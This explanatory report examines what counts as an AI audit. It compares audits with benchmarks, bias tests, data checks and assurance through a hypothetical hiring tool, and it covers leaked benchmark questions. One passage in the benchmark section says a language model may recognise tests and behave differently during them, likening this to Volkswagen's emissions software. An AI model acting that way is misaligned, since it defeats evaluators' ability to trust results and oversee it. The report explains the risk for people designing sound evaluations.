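# What Counts as an AI Audit, and How Audits Differ from Testing, Data Checks and Other Forms of Assurance

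## How AI systems are checked, and why the word "audit" is disputed

An AI audit is, roughly, an examination of an AI system or the organisation behind it, in which someone gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. AI systems are also checked in other ways. Developers score a system's answers on a fixed set of tasks, inspect its training data, or invite people to attack it to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Customers ask for paperwork, and regulators ask questions. Some people call nearly all of these checks audits, while others reserve the word for a demanding examination by an outsider. Lawmakers have begun to require audits even though people still disagree about what the word means. The journalist Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the field still had no standard for a rigorous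 audit.

### One hiring tool, from data to daily use

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the practices. A software vendor sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. An employer with a thousand applications for one kind of job buys it to help decide whom to interview. Real companies make such tools, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined several of them between August 2023 and May 2024, so there is a reasonable record of how such checks work in practice.

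Work begins with data because the tool learns from past applications. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that almost all of the companies used candidate information they had already collected from recruiters, usually after masking or removing names. In the invented case, the vendor's engineers look through the applications for gaps, duplicates, out-of-date records and groups of people who hardly appear. They call this data cleaning or a data quality check. Meanwhile, the privacy staff write a data protection impact assessment, which UK law requires when a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk.

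Next the engineers split the applications in two, train the model on one part and test it on the other, because a model can do well on applications it has already seen and still rank new ones badly. Most of the companies in the ICO's sample kept the two parts separate. One, which had built a large database from job networking sites and data vendors, had divided its records at random, and the ICO could not tell how it kept the parts separate afterwards. Companies measured accuracy with metrics such as precision (the share of applicants marked as suitable who were suitable) and recall (the share of suitable applicants the tool found). One company had launched without any planned accuracy test and relied on its tool being "at least better than random".

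The engineers also test for bias. Many of the companies used the four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If 600 men and 400 women apply and the employer interviews the top 100 in the ranking, 66 men and 34 women, the selection rates are 11% for men and 8.5% for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.77, so the tool fails. It might have passed if the employer had interviewed 200 people. A ranking has no selection rate until the employer chooses a cut-off, but the vendor has usually run the test months earlier with a cut-off of its own. Vendors use names such as testing, validation or adverse impact analysis for this work.

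*Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), suggests that employers buying an AI system ask for the vendor's impact and risk assessments and its model card, a standard summary of key facts about the model. It also suggests performance testing and a "bias audit". Its example is a system that scores applicants on their CVs and cover letters, much like the ranking tool. The bias audit covers sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and the results suggest that the system may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The buyer still goes ahead, but sends everyone who declares a disability to a human reviewer, and the supplier promises to repeat the audit every six months.

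This is the first check on the tool that anyone has called an "audit", and it is hard to see how it differs from what the vendor's engineers did earlier. DSIT defines a bias audit as a process for assessing a system's inputs and outputs to find out whether there is bias in them. The engineers did much the same with the four-fifths rule. DSIT's list of resources for bias audits includes both auditing firms and free software toolkits that the engineers could run themselves.

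Once the tool is in use, the checks become what most people would call monitoring. The vendor repeats its accuracy and bias tests, especially before an update. The employer follows the advice summarised in Personnel Today's *Responsible AI in recruitment guidance published* by collecting feedback from staff and applicants and asking whether the vendor still tests regularly.

The ICO, a regulator, also called its visits to companies audits, but they were very different from bias audits. With the companies' consent, ICO staff read policies and design documents, interviewed privacy and technical employees, and assessed what they found against data protection law. The ICO gave each company a report and made 296 recommendations in total. Its list of main methods does not include running the tools on test applicants. People in the same industry therefore use "audit" both for a calculation that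 can ignore how a company is run and for an inspection of how a company is run that may involve no calculation.

### Examiner, auditee and relying party

Any check of this kind involves three roles. The examiner gathers evidence and reaches a judgement. The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices the examiner checks (this report uses the term even when nobody would call the check an audit). The relying party acts on the conclusion. When the vendor's engineers test the ranking tool and the employer buys it based on their results, the engineers are the examiners, the vendor is the auditee and the employer is the relying party. A regulator, an insurer or an investor could also rely on those results. Job applicants have a lot at stake, but they will seldom see the results and can do little with them.

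One organisation can fill all three roles. A vendor that tests its tool only to decide whether it is ready to launch examines itself and relies on its own findings, which is fine. Problems start when someone else has to rely on the findings and cannot repeat the work, as is often the case for employers. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, observed in *Helping recruiters to innovate responsibly with data driven tools* (2021) that recruitment teams often lack the specialist knowledge to assess new technology, and it expected a growing need for independent validation.

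This is why people distinguish between first-party and third-party checks. The first party is the organisation responsible for the system, here the vendor. A third party is an examiner independent of the vendor and its customers. An employer that tests the tool before buying it is usually called the second party. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines third-party work differently, as work by people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include a colleague from another department, but Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues plainly mean outsiders, since they contrast their approach with internal governance.

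Independence also comes in degrees. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) places an outside team that works under contract, with limits on what it may share and when, in the middle of the scale. At the far end are examiners with no relationship to the company, who can criticise it freely but may lack the access they need to check very much. A researcher with no ties to the vendor could send the ranking tool a few hundred made-up applications through an employer's website and compare the outcomes, but she could not find out which applications the vendor had trained it on.

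### Assessment, evaluation, verification and assurance

Four more words come up often, and people use them loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the first three. The paper is about the companies building the most capable AI systems, but its definitions also work well elsewhere.

Evaluation means measuring or describing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Calculating that the ranking tool selects women at 0.77 times the rate of men is an evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. If the vendor advertises that its tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, checking that claim is verification, and a result of 0.77 shows that the claim is false. The calculation is the same in both cases, but only the second starts from a claim by the vendor. Assessment is the general term for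 any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both, so every check described so far, including the ICO's, is an assessment.

Assurance is harder to define, because people use the word for both a result and the work that leads to it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) treats it as the product of practices that can provide "justified confidence" that a system works in a trustworthy way and as claimed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness, whether the work is done by third parties or by developers and users of AI. Communication matters because, if the vendor's engineers run excellent tests but don't share the results, the vendor has grounds for confidence in the ranking tool but the employer doesn't.

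An audit is then one kind of assessment and one way of producing assurance, though some researchers divide the terms differently. Kim and colleagues say that audits cover the outcomes a system produces, mostly after launch, while assurance also covers the process of building it and continues throughout its life. They acknowledge that other researchers have used "audit" for what they call assurance. They chose "assurance" partly because "audit" sounded retrospective and punitive to them.

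### Where the talk of AI audits came from

Much of the early interest came from outsiders looking for discrimination. A standard example, also cited in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), is the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of an algorithm that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. The company that made the algorithm had not hired the journalists, who chose both the question and the standard for judging the results.

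*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed a different problem. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. Developers had some good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and personal data or preventing misuse of their systems, as well as bad ones. The paper proposed giving third-party auditors privileged and secure access to this private information to assess whether developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. Unlike ProPublica, which had worked from outside, these auditors would need the company's cooperation or a law to gain access.

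The 2020 proposal left open who should carry out audits. Brundage and colleagues listed government-backed bodies with the power to impose sanctions, arrangements between government agencies, private expert organisations, and internal auditing followed by publication of at least some of the results. They counted this last option as auditing even though it involves no outside examiner. They also conceded that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems, and they recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits.

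Legislators began regulating AI audits before auditing techniques were fully developed. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools using a specific bias metric. In 2026, California, Illinois and Virginia enacted measures on third-party AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Why the label matters

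Suppose the employer is choosing between two ranking tools. One vendor writes in its brochure that its tool "was tested", and the other writes that its tool "was audited". From the first claim, the employer learns only that somebody ran the tool, and a sensible buyer will ask what happened. From the second, the employer will probably infer that an outsider checked the tool and that it met some standard, but neither has to be true. Under DSIT's broad definition, both vendors could be describing the same short check by one of their own engineers, and neither has told the employer whether the result was 0.77 or 0.95.

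We can only guess how often buyers draw this inference, but the problem of overestimating audits is familiar enough to have a name. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more limited job that auditors have taken on. Bogen worries that a similar problem arises in policy when lawmakers require "audits" without saying what they want from them, and companies meet the requirement in form only, leaving everyone feeling safer than they should.

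Researchers have also been criticized for calling tests audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, describes a study in which researchers claimed to audit AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only how well the models performed, using figures such as sensitivity (the share of real cancers that a model catches). The model is only part of the system a clinic uses. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about tests of whether a system keeps working under changed conditions. On this view, a successful test provides evidence, and an audit begins when someone judges whether that evidence supports a particular claim.

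Even official definitions are inconsistent. NTIA states that organisations can audit their own systems, but in the next sentence it reserves "audit" for independent evaluations. The vendor's engineers may well be auditors under the first usage, but they cannot be under the second.

An employer who looks only for the word "audit" could also make the opposite mistake and give the vendor no credit for its checks. The vendor might test its tool every six months against a written threshold, keep the records and report the results to its managers without anybody calling this an audit.

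What counts as an audit, and has the vendor in the last case been carrying out audits without knowing it? If the employer insisted on a full audit, carried out by a third party and meeting every condition for the term, what would it gain that the vendor's routine tests do not provide?

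## What the word "audit" means

Several professions have written definitions of an audit, which overlap but don't fully agree. People who define AI audits have borrowed from most of these definitions.

### Audits before AI

Most people think first of financial audits. The word comes from the Latin for hearing, because officials once read their accounts aloud to someone who checked them. Today a company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accountant examines the evidence behind them and gives a written opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules, apart from errors too small to mislead anyone. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards auditors follow in many countries, says the purpose of an audit is to increase the confidence of the people who use the statements. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024),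 which adapts financial auditing to AI, lists investors, lenders and regulators among these users.

An audit can also examine an organisation's management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes it uses to manage something such as product quality or data security. The international guidance on such audits is *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it objectively, to determine how far the organisation meets the audit criteria. The criteria can be laws, contracts, industry standards or the organisation's own policies. Evidence can come from records, observation, measurement or tests.

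Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool has a written rule that its engineers must run the four-fifths test before every update and hold back any update that fails. An auditor picks ten past updates and asks for the test records. She finds only eight, so she reports two breaches and concludes that the vendor doesn't always follow its rule. She doesn't need to run the tool to do this. If the vendor's rule had set the threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the tool could go on selecting women at 0.77 times the rate of men, and the vendor could still pass the audit.

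IEEE, a professional association for engineers, distinguishes audits from four kinds of review in its standard for software reviews and audits (IEEE 2008). In a management review, managers check whether a project is on course. In a technical review, a qualified team judges whether the software suits its intended use and may suggest alternatives. In a walk-through, the author leads colleagues through the work while they raise problems, and in an inspection, colleagues search it for defects. An audit is narrower than most of these because it only checks whether the software, or the process of making it, complies with written requirements. Software that follows a bad specification would therefore pass an audit against that specification, though it should fail a technical review. An audit is also the only one of the five that must be done by someone independent of the work. Raji, Smart and colleagues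 (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, quote an IEEE definition of an audit as an "independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, standards, plans, specifications and the like. An IEEE definition from 1990, reproduced in the US Department of Energy's *Preparation for a Software Quality Audit*, also includes contracts.

Many large companies employ internal auditors, whose professional body is the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) describes internal auditing as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service" for improving an organisation's operations. The IIA uses "independent" to mean that nothing impairs the auditors' ability to do the work without bias, even though they usually work for the company they examine. In their assurance work, the auditors compare what they find with criteria, record any gap as a finding, and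 conclude whether performance is satisfactory. Their advisory work, which can include training staff or helping to design a new policy, provides no assurance.

Doctors and nurses carry out clinical audits of their own work. The UK's National Institute for Clinical Excellence described clinical audit in 2002 as a way to improve care by reviewing it systematically against explicit criteria and then making changes. A surgical team might take a guideline on how soon patients with a broken hip should have an operation, look up how long its last hundred patients waited, and change its rota if too many waited longer than that. It would measure again some months later. Clinical audit differs from research in that researchers try to find out which treatment is best, and auditors check whether patients are getting it.

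Social scientists use "audit" for an experiment in which researchers send out people or applications that match in every relevant way except one, such as race or sex, and compare how employers, landlords or lenders treat them. Some researchers keep the term for studies that use real people and call the version on paper a correspondence study. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a famous example in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs, some under typically white names and others under typically black names. The applications with white names received about 50% more callbacks. The employers did not know about the study. Sending matched applications to the ranking tool would be an audit in this sense, even if the vendor objected.

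### Testing, inspection and audit

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its sister body for electrical standards, have also tried to distinguish audits from the activities most similar to them. Their standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines the vocabulary of conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements.

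ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of something according to a procedure. When the vendor's engineers calculate that women's selection rate is 0.77 times men's, they are testing. They are still only testing if they add a comment that the result is below the 0.8 threshold, because ISO/IEC allows a test's output to include opinions about whether the thing tested meets its requirements.

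Inspection means examining something and determining whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. An employment lawyer would be inspecting the tool if she went through its screens and decided whether it gave rejected applicants a clear enough explanation, a requirement that leaves a lot to her judgement.

An audit is a process for "obtaining relevant information" about a subject and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the subject meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC adds that someone has to define the requirements before the audit so that the auditor knows what information to collect.

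Testing is fairly easy to tell apart from the other two, because a tester can measure something without comparing it with any requirement. Inspections and audits are much harder to tell apart, because both end with a judgement about whether something meets requirements. ISO/IEC lists products and services among the possible subjects of an audit, along with processes and management systems, which contradicts the common view that inspectors look at things and auditors look at organisations. The lawyer's inspection would seem to meet the definition of an audit too, provided she gathered her information with some care and was objective about it.

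This definition is also less strict than the one for management systems, because it doesn't require an audit to be "independent" or "documented". The engineers' four-fifths test nearly meets it.

### Definitions written for AI

NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines an AI audit broadly, as an evaluation of "performance and/or process against transparent criteria". An auditor could therefore examine how well the ranking tool works, how the vendor built it, or both. She can just verify the vendor's claims, or she can judge how trustworthy the tool is regardless of those claims. NTIA's glossary contradicts itself on whether companies can audit themselves.

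NTIA also describes an audit as broader than a conformity assessment. It doesn't explain why, but presumably an auditor can measure a system against criteria that have no pass mark. She might report the ratio of 0.77 as a measure of fairness and let the employer decide whether it is good enough. ISO/IEC does the reverse and treats audits as one type of conformity assessment activity. A vendor and an employer who relied on different official definitions could therefore disagree about whether an audit has to determine if the tool meets a requirement.

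The strictest definition comes from ForHumanity, an American non-profit that wants AI auditing to work like financial auditing. In *Taxonomy*, a short guide for the organisation, Carrier and Brown (2021) distinguish a casual "audit with a small 'a'", which can be any close look at an algorithm's fairness, from an Audit with a capital letter. Ryan Carrier founded ForHumanity, and Shea Brown runs BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms.

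Carrier and Brown reserve the word "Audit", with a capital A, for examinations against rules that a third party has written, that anyone can read, and that are binary, meaning that the auditor can establish conclusively whether the system complies. "Each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's" is binary because it sets a cut-off, while "the tool treats applicants fairly" is not. They classify examinations against less definite standards, such as the OECD's principles for AI, as assurance. They also require auditors to hold a certificate, write a public report, and bear legal liability for false statements. Auditors may take no money from the auditee except the audit fee, and ForHumanity's licences forbid anyone to audit and advise the same organisation within twelve months. Carrier and Brown concluded that most services then examining AI systems did not qualify as audits,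 even if they were sold as audits.

An accountant would probably object that financial audits are less binary than this. Under accounting rules, managers estimate what a brand is worth or how many customers will fail to pay, and auditors judge whether those estimates are reasonable. An auditor can also give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for a stated problem. If an audit required binary rules, much of the financial auditing that ForHumanity takes as its model would not qualify.

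Carrier and Brown state openly that ForHumanity also writes audit criteria, trains and certifies practitioners, and licenses auditing firms. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) reports more than 3,200 contributors to its criteria, certification schemes and courses. One of its drafts, *AEDT Certification Use Case Definitions* (2026), covers the certification of automated hiring tools, which include products like the ranking tool. A definition that requires binary rules from a third party creates demand for organisations that write them, so ForHumanity is not a neutral party in the argument over the definition. Somebody has to write the rules, though, and a charity with an open process is not an obviously bad choice.

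Other definitions fall between these two. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes the "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a standard. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* uses nearly the same wording but allows the evaluation to be internal. Brundage and colleagues restrict frontier AI auditing to third parties, and New York City's hiring law also requires an independent auditor.

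### Five candidate conditions

Five conditions recur in these definitions and the guidance around them. An audit has stated criteria. The examiner gathers evidence systematically, is competent to do the work, and is independent of the people responsible for what is being examined. The work ends in a documented conclusion that someone relies on. The older uses of the word meet these conditions to very different degrees.

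| Use of the word | Stated criteria | Systematic evidence | Competent examiner | Independence from those responsible | Documented conclusion and reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial audit | Accounting rules | Yes | Professional qualification | Outside firm | Opinion for investors, lenders and others |
| Management-system audit | Laws, standards, contracts or own policies | Yes | In the guidance, not the definition | Yes, with exceptions | Findings and a conclusion for whoever requested the audit |
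| Software audit | Specifications, standards, contracts | Implied | Not in the definition | Yes | IEEE does not specify what happens to the results |
| Internal audit | In assurance work, not always in advice | Yes | Yes | From the activity, not the employer | Conclusion for the board and managers |
| Clinical audit | Guideline or other explicit standard | Yes | Clinicians, often trainees | No | Used mainly by the clinicians themselves |
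| Audit study | A research question | Yes | Researchers | Yes | Published result, no particular relying party |

A condition isn't necessary if even one accepted use of "audit" lacks it. Only uses in which somebody examines something are fair counterexamples. A student who audits a university course attends the lectures without taking the exam and meets none of the five conditions, but this isn't a fair counterexample because the word has a different meaning there.

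Surprisingly, an audit doesn't need stated criteria. ISO has a separate standard for energy audits, in which an auditor analyses how a building or factory uses energy and reports ways to use less. The building or factory need not pass or fail any requirement. Audit studies are a less clear case. The researchers have in mind the standard that employers should treat equal applicants equally, but they could measure and report the gap in callbacks without it, and without saying what size of gap would be acceptable.

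Criteria are still worth keeping in a definition of AI audits, because without them "audit" would just be another word for evaluation. Criteria also help prevent selective reporting, especially when they are set in advance. The ranking tool's four-fifths result depends on the cut-off, so engineers who chose the cut-off after seeing several results could report whichever result they liked.

A stated criterion can still be too weak. A vendor could require only that its tool do better than random, check this carefully, and pass. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) cites Goodman and Trehu's term for this, "audit-washing", meaning the use of weak criteria to misrepresent an AI system. Commenters on NTIA's plans disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before there were agreed criteria for everything an auditor might examine. Raji and colleagues had suggested auditing companies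 against their own published AI principles as a stopgap, although they acknowledged complaints that such principles are vague.

Audits without evidence are much harder to find. The nearest thing may be the "First Amendment audit", in which American activists film in or around public buildings to see whether officials respect their right to do so. The activists don't sample buildings systematically, and may choose one where they expect a confrontation, but they do come away with a recording. Evidence therefore seems necessary, though people use the word "audit" even when the evidence isn't systematic. Systematic evidence matters to auditors because they can rarely examine everything. The previous edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) tied the confidence that a conclusion deserves to the appropriate use of sampling. An auditor who sent a few hundred matched pairs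 of invented applications through the employer's website could learn a lot about the ranking tool, but would learn almost nothing from a single application.

Auditors need competence to do an audit well, but not for their work to count as an audit. ISO defines an auditor as a person who conducts an audit, and lists competence separately, among its principles for auditors. The first principle in NASA's *Basics of Software Auditing* is that auditors should be qualified, both in auditing and in the subject. Yet trainee doctors regularly carry out clinical audits as part of learning the job. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, audited Enron badly, but nobody concludes that it did no audits. People who rely on an audit still need some sign that the auditor is competent. ForHumanity certifies auditors for this reason, but then somebody has to check the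 certifiers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* recounts that the accounting scholar Michael Power named this problem the "regress of mistrust". People who distrust an organisation transfer their trust to its auditors, who are then audited themselves.

People disagree most about whether an audit must be independent. In a clinical audit, the surgical team measures its own waiting times, and nobody thinks it is misusing the word. Internal audits can still be independent. ISO's general vocabulary for quality management, which the EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces in *Audit*, allows internal auditors to demonstrate independence by having no responsibility for the activity they audit. An internal auditor at the vendor who had never worked on the ranking tool could meet that condition, but the engineer who trained the model could not.

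ISO/IEC uses "independence" in a stricter sense, to mean freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The internal auditor does not meet this definition, because the vendor can promote or dismiss her. Neither does an outside consultant who carries out an internal audit under the vendor's control. ISO/IEC still treats that audit as first-party work, not as a third-party audit.

Even the weaker kind of independence has exceptions. In its 2018 edition, ISO asked for auditors to be independent of the activity they audited "wherever practicable", and accepted that small organisations might not fully achieve this. A start-up with four engineers would have had some justification for letting one of them audit the others' work, or perhaps even part of her own.

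The standards bodies also disagree about who counts as a third party. ISO classes audits by regulatory authorities as third-party audits. ISO/IEC gives regulators that protect consumers as an example of second parties, because they represent users' interests. The ICO's visits to recruitment companies could therefore be third-party audits under one standard and second-party audits under the other.

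Under ISO/IEC's scheme, an audit can finish before anyone has written a conclusion for outsiders. ISO/IEC groups audits with testing and inspection as ways of determining facts, and treats deciding and issuing a statement as later steps. ISO seems to have changed its mind about whether the definition of an audit should include the word "documented". The 2015 edition of its quality vocabulary included the word and the 2026 edition did not, but ISO added it to the definition in its 2026 auditing guidance, according to a note there.

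I don't think these cases show that an audit can do without a conclusion. Someone who collects evidence but never decides what it shows has started an audit and abandoned it. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence formally state that they are unable to give an opinion, so the reader still learns how the work ended. Reliance is easier to drop from the definition, because if a vendor commissions a careful audit and nobody relies on the report, it is still an audit.

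Strictly, only evidence and some kind of conclusion pass the test. A definition with only those two conditions would be too broad to be useful, because almost any competent engineering work would meet it. For AI, it is most sensible to add back stated criteria and a systematic method, which most formal definitions contain or imply, and to require the examiner to report the conclusion. An AI audit is then a systematic, evidence-based examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. This definition leaves the degree of independence open because the accepted uses differ on it. In a full audit, all five conditions are met and a third party conducts the examination.

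### Is the idea of an audit simply vague?

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) argues that the idea of an audit is vague, and that official definitions are idealized, describing what people hope audits will achieve more than what auditors can do. He did not think a better definition could fix this, because the vagueness was useful. It helped the idea spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental policy. A politician could call for an audit and benefit from the reputation of financial auditing without committing anyone to a particular procedure.

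Power thought the word had some meaning, and he listed four ingredients: independence from the matter being audited, the technical work of gathering evidence, a view based on that evidence, and a clearly defined object. His list overlaps with three of the five conditions but does not separately include stated criteria or competence.

His argument is strongest on independence. Most of the official definitions include the word, but the notes and guidance then reduce it to what a particular organisation can manage. ForHumanity's definition also fits his description closely. Carrier and Brown were describing an industry they wanted to exist. By their own account, most existing services failed their standard, and they hoped lawmakers would copy the system used for financial accounts.

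Power's argument is less convincing for criteria and evidence. One can usually find out whether the vendor wrote down a threshold before it ran the test, and whether it kept the results. IEEE's distinction between an audit and a walk-through is also clear enough for a team of programmers to apply. Power has a point about the outer boundary of the concept, because ISO/IEC's vocabulary does not clearly separate inspection from audit, but some parts of the concept can still be checked.

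A definition can also reasonably set an ideal, as long as nobody mistakes it for a description. The employer can put ForHumanity's requirements into a contract and refuse to pay if the vendor does not meet them. The danger Power saw arises when the employer asks only whether someone has audited the tool, because almost any vendor can answer yes under some definition of "audit".

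## Benchmark tests and data quality checks: what they establish

The vendor of the ranking tool will have test scores and notes on its data quality long before anyone proposes an audit, and an employer often gets no other evidence. Test scores and data checks can be good evidence, but usually for a narrower claim than people take them to support.

### How a benchmark test works

In a benchmark test, engineers run a system on a fixed set of tasks and score the answers. They keep the tasks fixed so they can compare two systems, or two versions of one system, on equal terms.

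The engineers first choose the tasks. For the ranking tool, they take 1,000 past applications that were kept out of training and that a recruiter had labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable". The tool gives each application a score, so the engineers also choose a cut-off and count every application above it as "suitable".

Next they fix the settings. A simple statistical model has few settings, but a tool built on a large language model has many, including the wording of the instructions, the randomness of the answers (the "temperature") and how long the model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gives every model instructions without worked examples. It sets the temperature to 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends something else. If a connection fails, it retries up to 30 times.

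Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the firm's combined index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 at high effort, which put it 15 points ahead of Opus 5.5 at low effort but 8 points behind it at maximum effort.

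Then the engineers score the answers. Accuracy is the share of applications for which the tool's answer matches the recruiter's label. Free-text answers are harder to score, and testers often use another AI model as the judge, so the score depends partly on the judge. Artificial Analysis and the data company Surge AI both run GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, with the same 100 tasks. They prepare the documents differently and use different judges, and Artificial Analysis warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

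Finally, the engineers report the tool's accuracy. If it classifies 870 of the 1,000 applications correctly, its accuracy is 87%, but another 1,000 applications from the same pool would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000), or about 0.021, so the engineers should report 87%, plus or minus 2 percentage points. They would need four times as many applications to halve that margin.

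The margin covers only chance variation in which applications were drawn. It doesn't allow for wrong labels, or for an employer whose applicants differ from those in the pool. It also doesn't show whether 87% is a good score. If recruiters had labelled 870 of the 1,000 applications "unsuitable", a tool that rejected everyone would also score 87%, without finding a single suitable applicant. A report that gives accuracy is therefore of little use unless it also gives the score a tool would get by assigning every application the more common label.

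### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A high score means less if the system has already seen some of the test questions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applications had leaked into the training data, and the tool got all 100 right. It then got 770 of the other 900 right, or 85.6%, which is a better estimate of how it will do on new applicants. That is only 1.4 points below the overall score of 87%, well within the margin of error, so nobody would suspect a leak from the score alone. If 500 had leaked and the tool got them all right, the same overall score would mean it got only 370 of the other 500 right, or 74%.

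Leaks like this can happen by accident. If someone applied twice and the engineers split the records at random, one copy may have ended up in the training data and the other in the test data.

Developers of large language models have a bigger problem, because they train on text from the web, where many benchmarks are available. Testing a model can also expose the questions, according to *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), because researchers often use an online service whose terms allow the company to learn from what users type. *TRUCE* cites a review which found that 42% of the papers it covered might have exposed test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, about 4.7 million items in all. Exposure doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the items, but outsiders have no good way to rule it out.

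Researchers have tried to use a model's behaviour to detect leaked test questions. They ask the model to complete a question from its opening words, or they show it the original among several paraphrases and see whether it picks the original suspiciously often. Rajore and colleagues concluded that none of these methods was foolproof and that keeping the questions private was better. The industry has moved in that direction. Since October 2026, tests with private questions or held-back answers have made up 60% of Artificial Analysis's index. Another risk is that models with tools can look up answers during the test. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark in the index, gives a score of zero to any attempt that a scanner flags for looking up the solution.

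Test questions are hard to keep private when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer sees every question and testers have to trust it not to keep them. A trusted third party can hold both the model and the questions, or the two sides can use special hardware or cryptography to hide each from the other. In 2024 the hardware added almost no time, while cryptography raised the time per item for one mid-sized language model from 0.05 seconds to 12 seconds. None of these methods helps an outsider judge whether the private questions are any good. Testers therefore have to choose between public questions, which leak, and private ones, which are hard to check.

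A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, even if it has never seen the questions. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. A language model can do something similar without being programmed to, because it can learn from its training what tests tend to look like. If the vendor's engineers invent 300 applications from one template, a ranking tool built on such a model might not treat them like real ones. Real past applications are safer, as are test applications that the engineers mix in with incoming ones. The problem is much less of a concern for older tools that add up points for experience and qualifications.

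### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The vendor might call its 87% "accuracy at identifying suitable candidates", but the engineers measured how often the tool agreed with past recruiters. The two are nearly the same if those recruiters had good judgement. But if they turned down everyone with a gap in their employment history, a tool that copied their decisions would still get a high score.

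The problem is worse when a vendor cites a score from a test of something else. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and other contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a benchmark "at the frontier of human knowledge". A vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool runs on the model with the best HLE score. An employer would learn from this that the model can answer difficult questions in subjects such as chemistry, but almost nothing about how the tool ranks warehouse supervisors.

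Some benchmarks test work closer to what a hiring tool does. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis includes a test in which models make decisions about 1,500 documents, including résumés, and extract facts from them. Another part of the index checks whether a model's decision stays the same when testers reorder or reword the options. This consistency is desirable in a hiring tool, but a tool can make the same wrong decision each time.

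Consistency should be tested separately because the usual score hides it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four closely related variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and variants. Much of this drop would occur even if errors were independent, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The inconsistency would still matter to a job applicant who would have been shortlisted if she had laid out her CV differently.

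### Auditing the test

One way to check construct validity is to edit the test items and see whether the answers change when they should. The tool's score for an application should fall if the engineers delete a required nursing licence, but hardly move if they change the font or reword a sentence. Many researchers call this an audit, although they are examining the benchmark and not an AI system that anyone uses.

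Such an audit is easy to get wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) carried one out and recorded their mistakes in *Auditing the Audit*. They used five language-model safety benchmarks: TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (recognising hate speech) and XSTest (refusing harmless requests). They ran two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each benchmark, which gave ten results.

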